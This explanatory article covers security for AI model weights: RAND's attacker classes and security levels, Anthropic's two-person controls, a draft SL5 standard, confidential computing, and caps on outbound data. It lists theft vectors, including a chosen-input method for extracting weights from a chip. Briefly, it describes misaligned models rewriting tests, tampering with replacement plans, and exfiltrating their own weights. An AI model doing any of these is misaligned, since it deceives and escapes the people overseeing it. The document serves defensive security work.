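# Protecting AI model weights from theft, and how that protection interacts with measures against misalignment

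## Model weights, their attackers and the five security levels

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, uses its weights to perform a long series of multiplications and additions on them, and turns the result back into text. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time to improve the output. Everything the trained model can do, from translating a letter to finding a flaw in a program, comes from the weights' final values, so anyone who copies those values has a working copy of the model.

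Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models therefore have to protect the weights from theft by criminals, foreign states and their own employees. They also have to prevent misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The two jobs share some tools but also interfere with each other. For example, an isolated network that keeps thieves from the weights can also keep alignment researchers from them.

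### The file

A company stores the weights as a file or a set of files, and the size is simple arithmetic. A model with 1 trillion weights (engineers also call them parameters) at 2 bytes each takes up

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes,

which fits on a hard drive from an electronics shop. Storing each weight in 1 byte halves that, usually at a small cost in quality. Frontier developers mostly keep their parameter counts secret, but the American research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, put frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow. Much of the vocabulary that people now use for weight security comes from that report.

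Two terabytes of weights are easy to carry away on a drive but hard to send over a network unnoticed, and RAND counts their size as an advantage for the defender. The model's architecture, the plan of its layers and how they connect, is so much smaller that an engineer can memorize it, and many more employees need to know it. Training data often come from the public web or commercial brokers, so the developer never had exclusive control of them. Protection therefore achieves the most when applied to the weights. But processors have to read the weights for every answer the model gives, and customers expect answers at all hours, so a company that sells access to a model cannot lock its weights away in offline storage.

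### What a thief gains

An attacker who steals the weights avoids nearly all the expense of developing the model. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 750 words. At that price, the estimated cost of training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens. The thief still needs processors to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, though RAND thinks an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

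A customer who wants to misuse the same model through the company's own service, by contrast, faces several safeguards. Filters screen requests and answers, and the company monitors accounts for suspicious patterns. It can also close an account or withdraw the model. These safeguards run on the company's machines and are not part of the model, so a stolen copy lacks them. The copy would still refuse some requests because the model was trained to, but someone who holds the weights can remove this behavior with further training, often with modest computing power.

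Theft is also permanent once copies of the file have spread. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The cases were a language model from Meta, which leaked online in March 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

Whether theft is the bigger danger depends on the attacker. A lone fraudster probably gains more from tricking the model through its public service than from stealing a 2-terabyte file that he lacks the hardware to run. Theft is most worrying for attackers with their own data centres and for models that could do serious harm. It is no longer a concern once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can download them.

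### Five classes of attacker

The protection that model weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the resources available to a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
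| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have legitimate access instead | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from hackers to recruiters of informants | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and tapped communications | Many intelligence agencies, leading state-sponsored groups |
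| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The top few operations of the most capable states |

The classes describe operations, and one state can run operations in several classes. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that such a state cares about most. So a company deciding whether to plan for OC5 has to guess whether stealing its model would be among a major state's few highest priorities.

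If anything, the budgets make defenders look more secure than they are. RAND argues that a state has usually paid for its tools already and uses them many times, so its next operation costs far less than the tools' full price. Security estimates commonly count that full price, for instance $500,000 to buy or develop an exploit for an unknown flaw in a web browser.

OC3 is an odd mixture. A crime syndicate has skill and equipment but starts outside the company. A disgruntled senior researcher may have no hacking skill at all and yet be able to reach the weights on an ordinary working day. RAND puts them together because defending against either takes a similar level of investment, even though the specific defences only partly overlap. (An AI model that works inside its developer's systems also starts with legitimate access, which is why some researchers treat it as an insider.)

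All five definitions specify human staff and working time, and this is now their most outdated part. Frontier models have become much better at hacking since 2024, so a small group that can run many capable AI agents may get the labour of an OC3 operation without hiring ten professionals.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, which are techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. RAND included a technique if it found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public. The list covers only theft, so it leaves out sabotage such as poisoning a model's training data, which corrupts the model without taking it.

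For each vector the experts judged how likely an operation from each class would be to pull it off, and RAND condensed their answers into a score from 1 to 5. The scores stand for bands of probability:

- 1: up to 20 percent
- 2: 20 to 40 percent
- 3: 40 to 60 percent
- 4: 60 to 80 percent
- 5: more than 80 percent

The vectors fall into nine categories. The table below takes one example from each, with the scores that RAND gave it.

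| Category | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Finding and using a "zero-day", a software flaw that its maker does not know about | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | Social engineering, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | Using a programming flaw in the software that decides who may open what | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
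| Bypassing the primary security system | Finding an extra, less secure copy of the weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | Using an existing flaw in the machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | A side-channel attack, which reads secrets from a machine's timing, power use or radio emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Unauthorized physical access | Planting a rigged device, such as a $180 USB cable that gives remote control of a computer | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
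| Supply chain attacks | Tampering with outside code that the company builds into its own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

In its press release for the study, RAND (2024) highlighted flaws in machine-learning software, the libraries and tools with which a company trains and runs its models. The study gives an amateur less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting such a flaw, a lone professional 20 to 40 percent, a ten-person syndicate 60 to 80 percent, and the most capable state more than 80 percent. An ordinary state operation is in the same range as the syndicate, so a company that worries only about states overlooks syndicates that pose a similar threat by this route.

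These numbers are the odds that one operation succeeds at one step against an average technology company with only basic, widely available defences, not the odds of losing the weights. A real theft usually takes several steps, and three steps with an 80 percent chance each would all succeed only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Repeated attempts raise the odds of success, so if twenty amateurs each have a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. This assumes the attempts are independent, which is not quite true because all twenty face the same defences.

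The scores are also opinions, which RAND describes as a rough centre of mass of the experts' views. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 but much less about states, and they disagreed most about side-channel attacks and large stocks of zero-days. RAND suspects that the list errs towards optimism, because many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. It also marked seven vectors as ones that could change very rapidly: all five AI-specific vectors, plus social engineering and password cracking.

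The lowest scores show how states differ from other attackers. Nine vectors in the full table score 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5 (RAND counts eight in its text). They include placing a spy among the job applicants, pressuring the company through its investors or other organisations with leverage over it, and armed break-in. A security team used to dealing with criminals may never have had to consider any of them.

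### Five security levels

RAND then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. For example, a system at SL3 can likely thwart OC3 operations.

- SL1 stops amateurs, and a company gets much of it simply by using modern cloud services and ready-made security products.
- SL2 stops most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. It consists mainly of good industry practice applied everywhere, and it does not cover insiders.
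- SL3 stops crime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state agencies.
- SL5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and calls for keeping the weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use.

Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it. As a rough rule, a defence against a given attack is introduced at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that attack. Side-channel attacks score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so the first protections against them appear at SL4, and the more elaborate ones at SL5. RAND then adjusted the lists in rounds of discussion with the experts, because the rule doesn't account for how defences depend on one another.

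RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was out of reach and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. None of the definitions attaches a percentage or a number of years to "thwart", so two people can agree that a company needs SL5 while having quite different risks in mind.

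The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed about the levels above it. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, SL5 only makes theft slower and more expensive, and a developer should also plan how to respond if the weights are stolen. The SL4 and SL5 benchmarks are best read as informed proposals that nobody had tested as a whole when RAND wrote them.

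A single number also does not show that the routes of attack are independent. Excellent software security does not protect against a bribed employee, and guarding most copies of the weights well does not help if an attacker can steal a forgotten copy from a poorly guarded server. A company that meets most of the SL4 list but neglects staff vetting is not close to SL4 against an intelligence agency that recruits insiders.

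*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), applies the same five attacker classes to the know-how for building models, which can leak in a conversation without any weights leaving the company. It calls the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 (W for weights) and the new ones ISL1 to ISL5 (I for insights). A company may choose different levels for the two, for instance WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its know-how. Plain "SL" remains the common name for the weight levels.

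### SL is not ASL

Readers often confuse RAND's SLs with ASLs, the AI Safety Levels that Anthropic introduced in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 and based on laboratory biosafety levels. A model's ASL depends on what the model can do. Once a model could give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, the policy required stricter safeguards against both misuse by customers and theft of the weights. An SL covers only theft, and it depends on which attackers the defences can stop, regardless of how dangerous the model is. A dangerous model on an office laptop would therefore call for a high ASL but barely reach SL1.

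The ASL and SL numbers do not correspond, so announcing ASL-3 safeguards is not a claim to have reached SL3. RAND observed in 2024 that company policies tied security to a model's risk but did not yet include concrete plans for the security measures, and it offered its levels as a rough blueprint for those plans. A company can therefore use the two scales together, with an ASL-type policy to determine when a model needs more protection and the SL scale to specify how much.

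### Misalignment and the measures against it

RAND's framework deals with people who want to steal a model, whereas misalignment is a problem with the model itself, which pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. In a mild case, a coding model asked to make a program pass its tests rewrites the tests. Developers try to prevent or catch such behaviour in four main ways: training, testing, interpretability research and monitoring. In one form of training, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, made models so much more usable that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it as an example of know-how that would have been worth stealing before its publication. In testing, evaluators might put a model in a staged office, let it find out that it will be replaced, and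 watch whether it tampers with the plan. Interpretability research examines the model's internal workings, for example by training a small classifier on the numbers inside the network to detect when the model gives an answer that it internally represents as false. Monitoring checks what the model does in use. For example, a second model might read every command that a coding agent issues and stop the suspicious ones until a person has looked at them. Training and interpretability research need access to the weights, or at least to a machine that holds them and exposes what happens inside the model.

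## Controls on people, software, hardware and buildings from SL3 to SL5

A thief could reach the weights through any person or program that can read them, including the researchers who train a model or study its internal workings. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good practice that any technology company could adopt. From SL3 upward, the controls focus increasingly on the weights themselves. They reduce the number of people, programs and machines that can read the weights, and they limit or record what each can do with them.

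### SL3: fewer ways in

RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 assumes that the attacker already has something the company did not expect, such as a staff login, a zero-day, or a better understanding of the system than its builders have. Fixing individual flaws won't stop such an attacker, so RAND emphasizes shrinking the attack surface, meaning all the places an attacker could target. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who holds that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and finding a bug there is just a detail.

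The company keeps the weights in central storage on dedicated machines, and employees work with them only through a software interface that makes copying hard. A researcher could submit ten thousand prompts and collect the answers, but no command returns the weights file itself. The code behind the interface offers only simple operations and uses as little outside software as possible. A second, independent layer of security has to hold if the first one fails. RAND adds regular sweeps of the data centre for intruders and rogue devices, honeypots (fake targets that raise an alarm when someone accesses them), and an elite outside team that attacks the company with access to its designs and code. The company also has to secure its supply chain, including the supply of air conditioners.

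Many of these measures target insiders, but they also work against outsiders, because a hacker using an employee's stolen login looks much like that employee.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) specifies 262 controls against organized criminals and insiders, covering 31 highly feasible attack vectors. RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security requirements from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each entry is a short requirement with blanks for the organization to fill in. For example, the entry on dual authorization requires two people to approve whichever commands the organization specifies, which for an AI company could include exporting the weights. Security staff and auditors who know the catalogue can therefore use the new controls without learning another system.

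RAND intends companies to introduce the controls in stages within 6 to 12 months. It published them on August 25, 2026, so nobody has had time to test that estimate.

### Two-person authorization at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a comparable set of controls in actual use. The company introduced more than 100 of them for its model Claude Opus 4. (The attackers that ASL-3 and SL3 cover overlap a good deal.)

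The central control on staff is two-party authorization. An employee who needs access to the weights authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason, and waits for a second person to approve the request. Access expires automatically after a limited time. A thief who takes over one account must still deceive or recruit someone else, and has fewer open sessions to hijack.

Suppose twenty employees can take part in authorizing access, and each has a 1 percent chance of betraying the company in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, while the chance that two or more do is about 1.7 percent. Requiring a second signature therefore cuts the risk roughly tenfold, as long as the betrayals are independent. They may well not be, because an intelligence agency that has recruited one employee can ask which colleagues are in debt or approve requests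 without reading them. The NIST catalogue suggests rotating authorization duties to make collusion harder.

Anthropic's work computers run only programs on an approved list, which blocks less sophisticated malware. Some changes to the code around the weights and the security systems need extra reviews, and every change must carry a cryptographic signature. Claude helps review routine changes so that these requirements don't slow engineers down too much. The company had also begun to cap the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights. At the time, 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or closely related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent that its policy had anticipated.

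ASL-3 covers fewer insiders than SL3. Anthropic counts employees as "basic" insiders, whom ASL-3 covers, only if they have no access to the systems that process the weights. Employees who have standing access, or can request temporary access, are "sophisticated" insiders. They are out of scope, as are state programmes that specifically target the company. RAND's SL3 does not exclude employees with access. Two-party authorization surely makes theft harder for Anthropic's sophisticated insiders too, but the company did not claim that ASL-3 would stop them. It also said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses", and an attacker needs only one that leads to the weights.

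Public evidence on other companies is thin. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few had perhaps started on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She co-led a project to make SL5 possible and knew many of the companies, but this was her personal impression and is now more than a year old. More recently, the think tank IAPS judged in *After Mythos* that most frontier companies were still vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states. If so, most have not reached SL3, which is meant to stop such criminals.

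### SL4: moving protection into hardware

SL4 is meant to stop ordinary operations by leading state agencies, which RAND gives a better than 80 percent chance of finding and using a zero-day against a company with basic defences. A company should therefore expect these attackers to take control of some of its software, including software that enforces its security rules, so the SL4 benchmark moves several protections into hardware. For example, a physical limit on the connection to the weight storage still restricts how much data can leave after an attacker has taken over the program that was meant to limit it. An intruder with full control of a machine could also delete the log of what he did there, so RAND wants hardware to protect the logs. It also wants specialized hardware at every external interface.

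SL4 also isolates the weight storage and reduces its ability to communicate. Staff may not bring devices near it. Guards and digital systems watch it more closely than at SL3, and the company logs every entry. The company delays some sensitive interactions with the weights to allow time for review. Employees' computers also become simpler. RAND's example is the limited interfaces of a Chromebook, a laptop built around a web browser.

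The first protections against side-channel attacks also appear here, but the storage has to withstand only the simplest TEMPEST attacks, which are side-channel attacks that read radio signals or power use.

The benchmark, which RAND wrote in 2024, also requires confidential computing "when available". Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted outside the chip that uses them. The qualification matters even more at SL5, where an attacker may have physical access to the machines.

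### The draft standard for SL5

RAND's 2024 study outlined SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, has since begun to turn that outline into a detailed specification, with about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March. Like RAND's SL3 controls, it follows the NIST catalogue, but it covers only the parts that a company must plan years ahead. Most of the other controls needed for SL5 are left for future versions. An updated text with the same title (SL5 Task Force, 2026), dated June 4, lists 43 controls in 10 families, though it appears to be a working copy, not a formal release.

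The draft by Thiergart and colleagues assumes the OC5 attacker from RAND's scale, with about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. Such an attacker might want to sabotage a model as well as steal it, so besides the weights, the draft covers research that would help a rival build a comparable model, inputs that someone could poison, and outputs that someone could use to distill a copy. It counts misaligned models as a distinct kind of insider but contains no measures specific to them yet.

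The draft is intended mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. According to the draft, such a company gets more value from using a model internally than from selling access to it. This assumption makes the design much easier, because the protected network needs no connection to the public. It also means that the company could not sell access to a protected model from that network. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep running its models at all under SL5, and the draft answers this only for internal use.

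### Weight enclaves

The draft's design places weight enclaves inside a larger SL5 Network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Researchers do most of their work on the SL5 Network, which can span several sites, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco. The enclaves hold the protected models and every system that has to read their weights, whether for training, producing answers or interpretability research.

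An enclave runs only code that the company has tested, approved and cryptographically signed. Anyone who wants to try a new method on the model has to write and test the code elsewhere, get it signed and then send it in, which slows research on the model's internals. Results come out through a connection with a strict speed limit.

In automated research, a model that designs its own experiments may write more code than people have time to review. Thiergart and colleagues run this code in the outer network, on confined machines with few privileges. The model stays in the enclave and sends its experiments out, so unreviewed code never gets direct access to the weights.

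Links between sites are a weak point, since an attacker can tap a long cable far from any guard. The draft requires at least two encryption devices in series on each link, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. It leaves open whether this would be enough against a state, and therefore confines each enclave to a single building and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Data too large for the capped connection has to travel on encrypted drives.

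This rule could prevent developers from training a protected model across several sites, because chips exchange updates continually in ordinary training. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative alternative in which sites train separately and exchange updates once a day on physical drives. One of the main open questions in the draft is whether a frontier model could train well that way.

### Buildings for classified work

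The draft's building requirements draw on Intelligence Community Directive 705, the American rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Every machine with network access to protected information must be in a "Red Zone" built to these standards. "Black Zones" may be in the same building but have no network path to the protected information.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form one continuous barrier, with soundproofing to prevent eavesdropping. The rules forbid windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind an employee. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls are banned. Shielding blocks radio signals, and equipment smooths the power supply so that an eavesdropper on the power line learns nothing.

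The racks that hold the weights get their own shielding, which reduces signals at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. The authors are unsure whether a company needs the full 100 decibels, since the building is already shielded.

Under the government's rules, a government official decides whether a room meets the standard, whereas the draft leaves that decision to the company's own chief security officer or site manager. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that self-certification may give much less assurance. Their worry seems justified, because the person who signs off works for the company that pays for the building and wants to start using it.

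### Staff vetting

The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by its access to protected models and critical systems. Screening, monitoring and personal obligations increase with the level.

| Level | Screening and monitoring | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Baseline checks, repeated every 18 months at SenL-1; periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | A standard non-disclosure agreement and monitoring |
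| SenL-3 | More frequent screening and closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references | Two-person approval of sensitive actions; giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, with new screening every 13 months; intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians of the weights; restrictions on later employment |

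Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for American security clearances. A company can check the answers only against sources that private firms may lawfully use, without the government records available to a government investigator. A carefully prepared spy could have a clean criminal record, genuine references and a real degree. Thiergart and colleagues call the five levels the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance system, but doubt whether that is enough against the attacker they assume.

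Two-person control partly makes up for this. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. Two people must approve operations on the weights, at least one of them at SenL-5. The company can enforce this with cryptography, for example by splitting a key so that neither person's share works alone.

Taken literally, the escort rule would require every researcher who uses the SL5 Network to have either SenL-5 status or a permanent escort, because every computer on that network has to be in a Red Zone. Yet the draft describes SenL-5 as a level for custodians of the weights. The later working text, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, instead focuses on people with unescorted access to the enclaves, who would be a far smaller group. It also lets companies choose between a formal partnership with the government,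 which could use official investigations, and the SenL system, which they can run alone.

Copying the official clearance system would create its own problems. Thiergart thinks that American clearances take too long for AI companies, and that dividing staff into sealed compartments, as secret government programmes do, would reduce productivity too much. She also points out that a large share of the technical staff are not US citizens. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in the law and policy journal Just Security, proposes that AI companies adapt the technology control plans that firms in other industries have long used to manage foreign employees' access to export-controlled technology. These plans would include vetting. They could let companies keep the staff they depend on, but wouldn't give them the records they need to recognize a well-prepared spy of any nationality.

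### Confidential computing, step by step

In an ordinary AI server, a general-purpose processor, called the host, manages the machine and passes the weights to specialized AI chips that do most of the calculation. A company can encrypt the weights on the drive and on the network. But if the host decrypts them before passing them on, anyone who controls the host can read them. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights even then. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues require, it works as follows:

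1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each AI chip, where the host cannot read it. The key serves as the chip's identity.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software (firmware) carries the manufacturer's signature, and refuses to run anything else. It also records a cryptographic fingerprint of what it has loaded.
3. The chip signs this fingerprint and sends it to the system that holds the weights. This is called attestation. The system checks the signature and sends the weights only to a genuine chip with approved firmware.
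4. The weights travel through the host in encrypted form. The chip blocks the host from the relevant part of its memory, and only then decrypts them.
5. The chip checks the signature on every piece of code before running it. If it works together with other AI chips, it first checks their identity and then encrypts everything it sends them.
6. When the work is finished, the chip encrypts the results and only then gives the host access to that memory again.

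The order matters in steps 4 and 6 because a compromised host could copy the weights if the chip decrypted them even a moment before blocking the host.

Chips on sale today provide parts of this, and the draft names three gaps. One is that the AI chip may still depend on the host processor. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code checking on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips both rely on a protected area inside the host processor. An attacker who breaks into that area could get around both, even if the AI chip has no flaw.

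Physical attacks are another gap, because the makers of commercial chips exclude them from the threats they promise to stop. A chip needs the weights in readable form to calculate with them, so a person with the right equipment could try to read them from its circuits or memory. A locked data centre may be enough protection for many cloud customers, but an OC5 operation might have a technician inside the building or get hold of a chip before delivery. The draft therefore requires chips that detect tampering, and suggests that they could respond by erasing their secrets.

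The most subtle gap concerns permitted operations that leak data in combination. A layer of a model contains a large table of weights, which the chip multiplies by a list of input numbers. Suppose that a compromised host may choose the list and read the result. It enters a 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, and the result is the first column of the table:

W × (1, 0, 0, …, 0) = first column of W.

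Moving the 1 to the second position gives the second column, so if the table has 10,000 columns, the host has the entire layer after 10,000 multiplications. Checking signatures cannot stop this theft, because each multiplication uses signed code and looks like normal work.

Thiergart and colleagues see two promising solutions. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the need to trust the host and has the chip's firmware check that operations run in an approved order. The other solution is to combine many operations into a single approved program, called a fused kernel. The host can then read only the inputs and final outputs, and can no longer feed chosen values into a middle layer. Companies could build fused kernels without waiting for chip makers, though the software would be more complicated. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether either method is practical for the work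 an enclave has to support. Interpretability research looks particularly hard to support, because its purpose is to read the intermediate values.

### Suppliers and outside data

All of these steps depend on the chip being what its manufacturer intended. Someone who alters the design or interferes during production could add a backdoor, and the chip might still pass every attestation check. The draft therefore applies NIST's supply chain rules. A company keeps a list of its suppliers ranked by importance, checks them continually, and extends its security requirements to its suppliers' suppliers. Where it can, it buys critical parts from more than one source. It inspects important components before first use, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests, and tests the security features on a sample of the AI chips it receives.

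Examining a random sample of chips can reveal that a whole production run is faulty, but it is a poor way to find a few altered chips. If 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 have been tampered with and the company examines 100 at random, it has about a 10 percent chance of picking at least one of them. Even if it does, it might not recognize the change.

Thiergart and colleagues also treat outside data as part of the supply chain, because text or code from the internet can carry an attack on a model that trains on it or reads it. New data first goes to a separate staging area, which keeps it away from the models while automated systems look for signs of manipulation and people review what those systems flag. They admit that no current detector is reliable against a sophisticated attacker, so someone who can fool the detector can still get data through to the models.

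### What takes years

Some controls, such as signed code changes and two-party authorization, are comparatively quick to introduce, and Anthropic already required both in 2025. An SL5 building takes much longer because the shielding and continuous walls have to be part of the construction. Vetting requires investigators, interviewers and lawyers. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely a company can monitor its staff.

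Security features in AI chips are probably the hardest control for companies to add late. They take years to develop, and manufacturers have to include them before "tapeout", when the finished design goes to the factory. A company that states its requirements after a chip comes out has to wait for a later generation. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

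The Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The six-month target is for a company that already has the building, the chips and the vetted staff. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, so even a project that runs on schedule may finish after they arrive. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology considers it likely that companies on the present path will automate AI research before they reach SL5. The models that most need SL5 would then spend their first months or years with weaker protection.

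### Can any of this stop a state?

The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed most about how to defend against the strongest states. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing would much hinder those states.

SL3 measures may stop some attacks by states, but they include no specific defences against attacks that only states can manage. RAND chose them for what criminals and insiders can do. SL3 already assumes an attacker with an insider's access, and a state hacker who breaks in will often have no more than that, so they will face the same narrow interface and need a second person's approval. But a state can also attack the software that enforces these rules, or the hardware beneath it. Two-party authorization might still stop a spy who gets hired, but it does nothing about radio signals leaking from a server.

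States can also attack repeatedly. Suppose SL3 defeated 90 percent of state operations, and a company faced five of them a year. If the operations are independent, the chance that all fifteen would fail over three years is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 percent. Even if SL3 defeated 99 percent, the company would have a 14 percent chance of losing its weights in that time. Five a year is only an illustration, but American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 alone, according to a press report that RAND cites. SL3 is therefore enough only if it defeats an extremely high share of operations or if states have very little interest in the weights, and the second is hard to believe for a model that can automate research.

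Past breaches support the pessimists. RAND lists American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. The intelligence agencies are the most worrying example, because they already had the cleared staff and protected rooms that the SL5 draft's controls are meant to imitate. Cutting a network off from the internet is not enough either, since the Stuxnet malware reached the controls of Iran's centrifuges even though they were offline.

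Isolation may protect model weights better than it has protected other secrets, because a thief has to get an entire file of several terabytes out of the enclave, either over a slow connection or on a drive carried past guards. Stuxnet only had to get into an isolated network and cause damage, and the hacking tools that leaked from the CIA would have been far easier to carry out than model weights. Isolation offers much less protection against sabotage, or against the theft of a training method that fits in a few lines of code.

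Pessimists also overlook how few of its best operations a state can mount. A top cyber power can run far more OC4 operations than OC5 ones. If a company reliably stopped OC4 operations, the state would have to use one of its few OC5 operations on the weights and give up another target, which is an obstacle even if the operation succeeds. Thiergart similarly says that companies can at least make attacks much more expensive. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, also does not promise complete protection. The proposed national programme would protect AI systems from the overwhelming majority of attackers and give the country the option of securing them against the strongest states.

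SL3 is therefore probably too weak against a determined state, but the higher levels would make theft of the weights slower, rarer and more expensive. We can still only guess how much they would hinder an OC5 operation, because the design exists mostly on paper. *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile published by the research training programme MATS, describes mock SL5 data centres that her team is prototyping with frontier AI companies. Attacks on these by people with experience of state operations would be a much better test than another round of expert opinion, especially for staff vetting and the network links between sites, which are among the main uncertainties listed in the draft.

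## Limiting how much data can leave

A thief who has broken into a company's systems still has to get the weights out. As Karvonen notes in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024), weights can leave a data centre either physically, for example on a hard drive, or through its internet connection. An outbound limit is a hard cap on how much data can leave through that connection in a given time. Because the weights are large, a low enough cap means that sending them takes months, even if the thief controls every computer in the building and nobody notices him.

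Companies can consider such a cap because a language model's useful output is small. A page of 500 English words takes about 3,000 bytes, so a connection that carries 100 kilobytes a second can still deliver 33 pages a second, or almost 3 million a day.

### The arithmetic

The time a thief needs is

time to steal = size of the weights / (compression factor × outbound rate),

with the size in bytes and the rate in bytes per second. The compression factor says how many times smaller the thief makes the file before sending it. For the 2-terabyte model from the first section, the formula gives:

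| Outbound rate | Compression factor | Time to steal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) a second | 1 | 4.4 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 1 | 231 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 16 | 14 days |

The formula assumes that the thief can use the whole connection. If answers to customers normally fill 90 percent of it and the company would notice if they stopped, the thief can use only the remaining tenth and needs ten times as long. But a company with millions of customers has to set its cap far above 100 kilobytes a second. How well the method works therefore depends on how much data a model has to send out compared with the size of its weights.

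### Greenblatt's proposal

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, developed this idea in February 2024 in *Preventing exfiltration via upload limits seems promising* (Greenblatt, 2024), which now also appears as *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He expected that security specialists already knew the basic proposal, but his post added many of the details that later work builds on. He had both human thieves and misaligned models in mind, since a cap works the same way whoever is sending the data.

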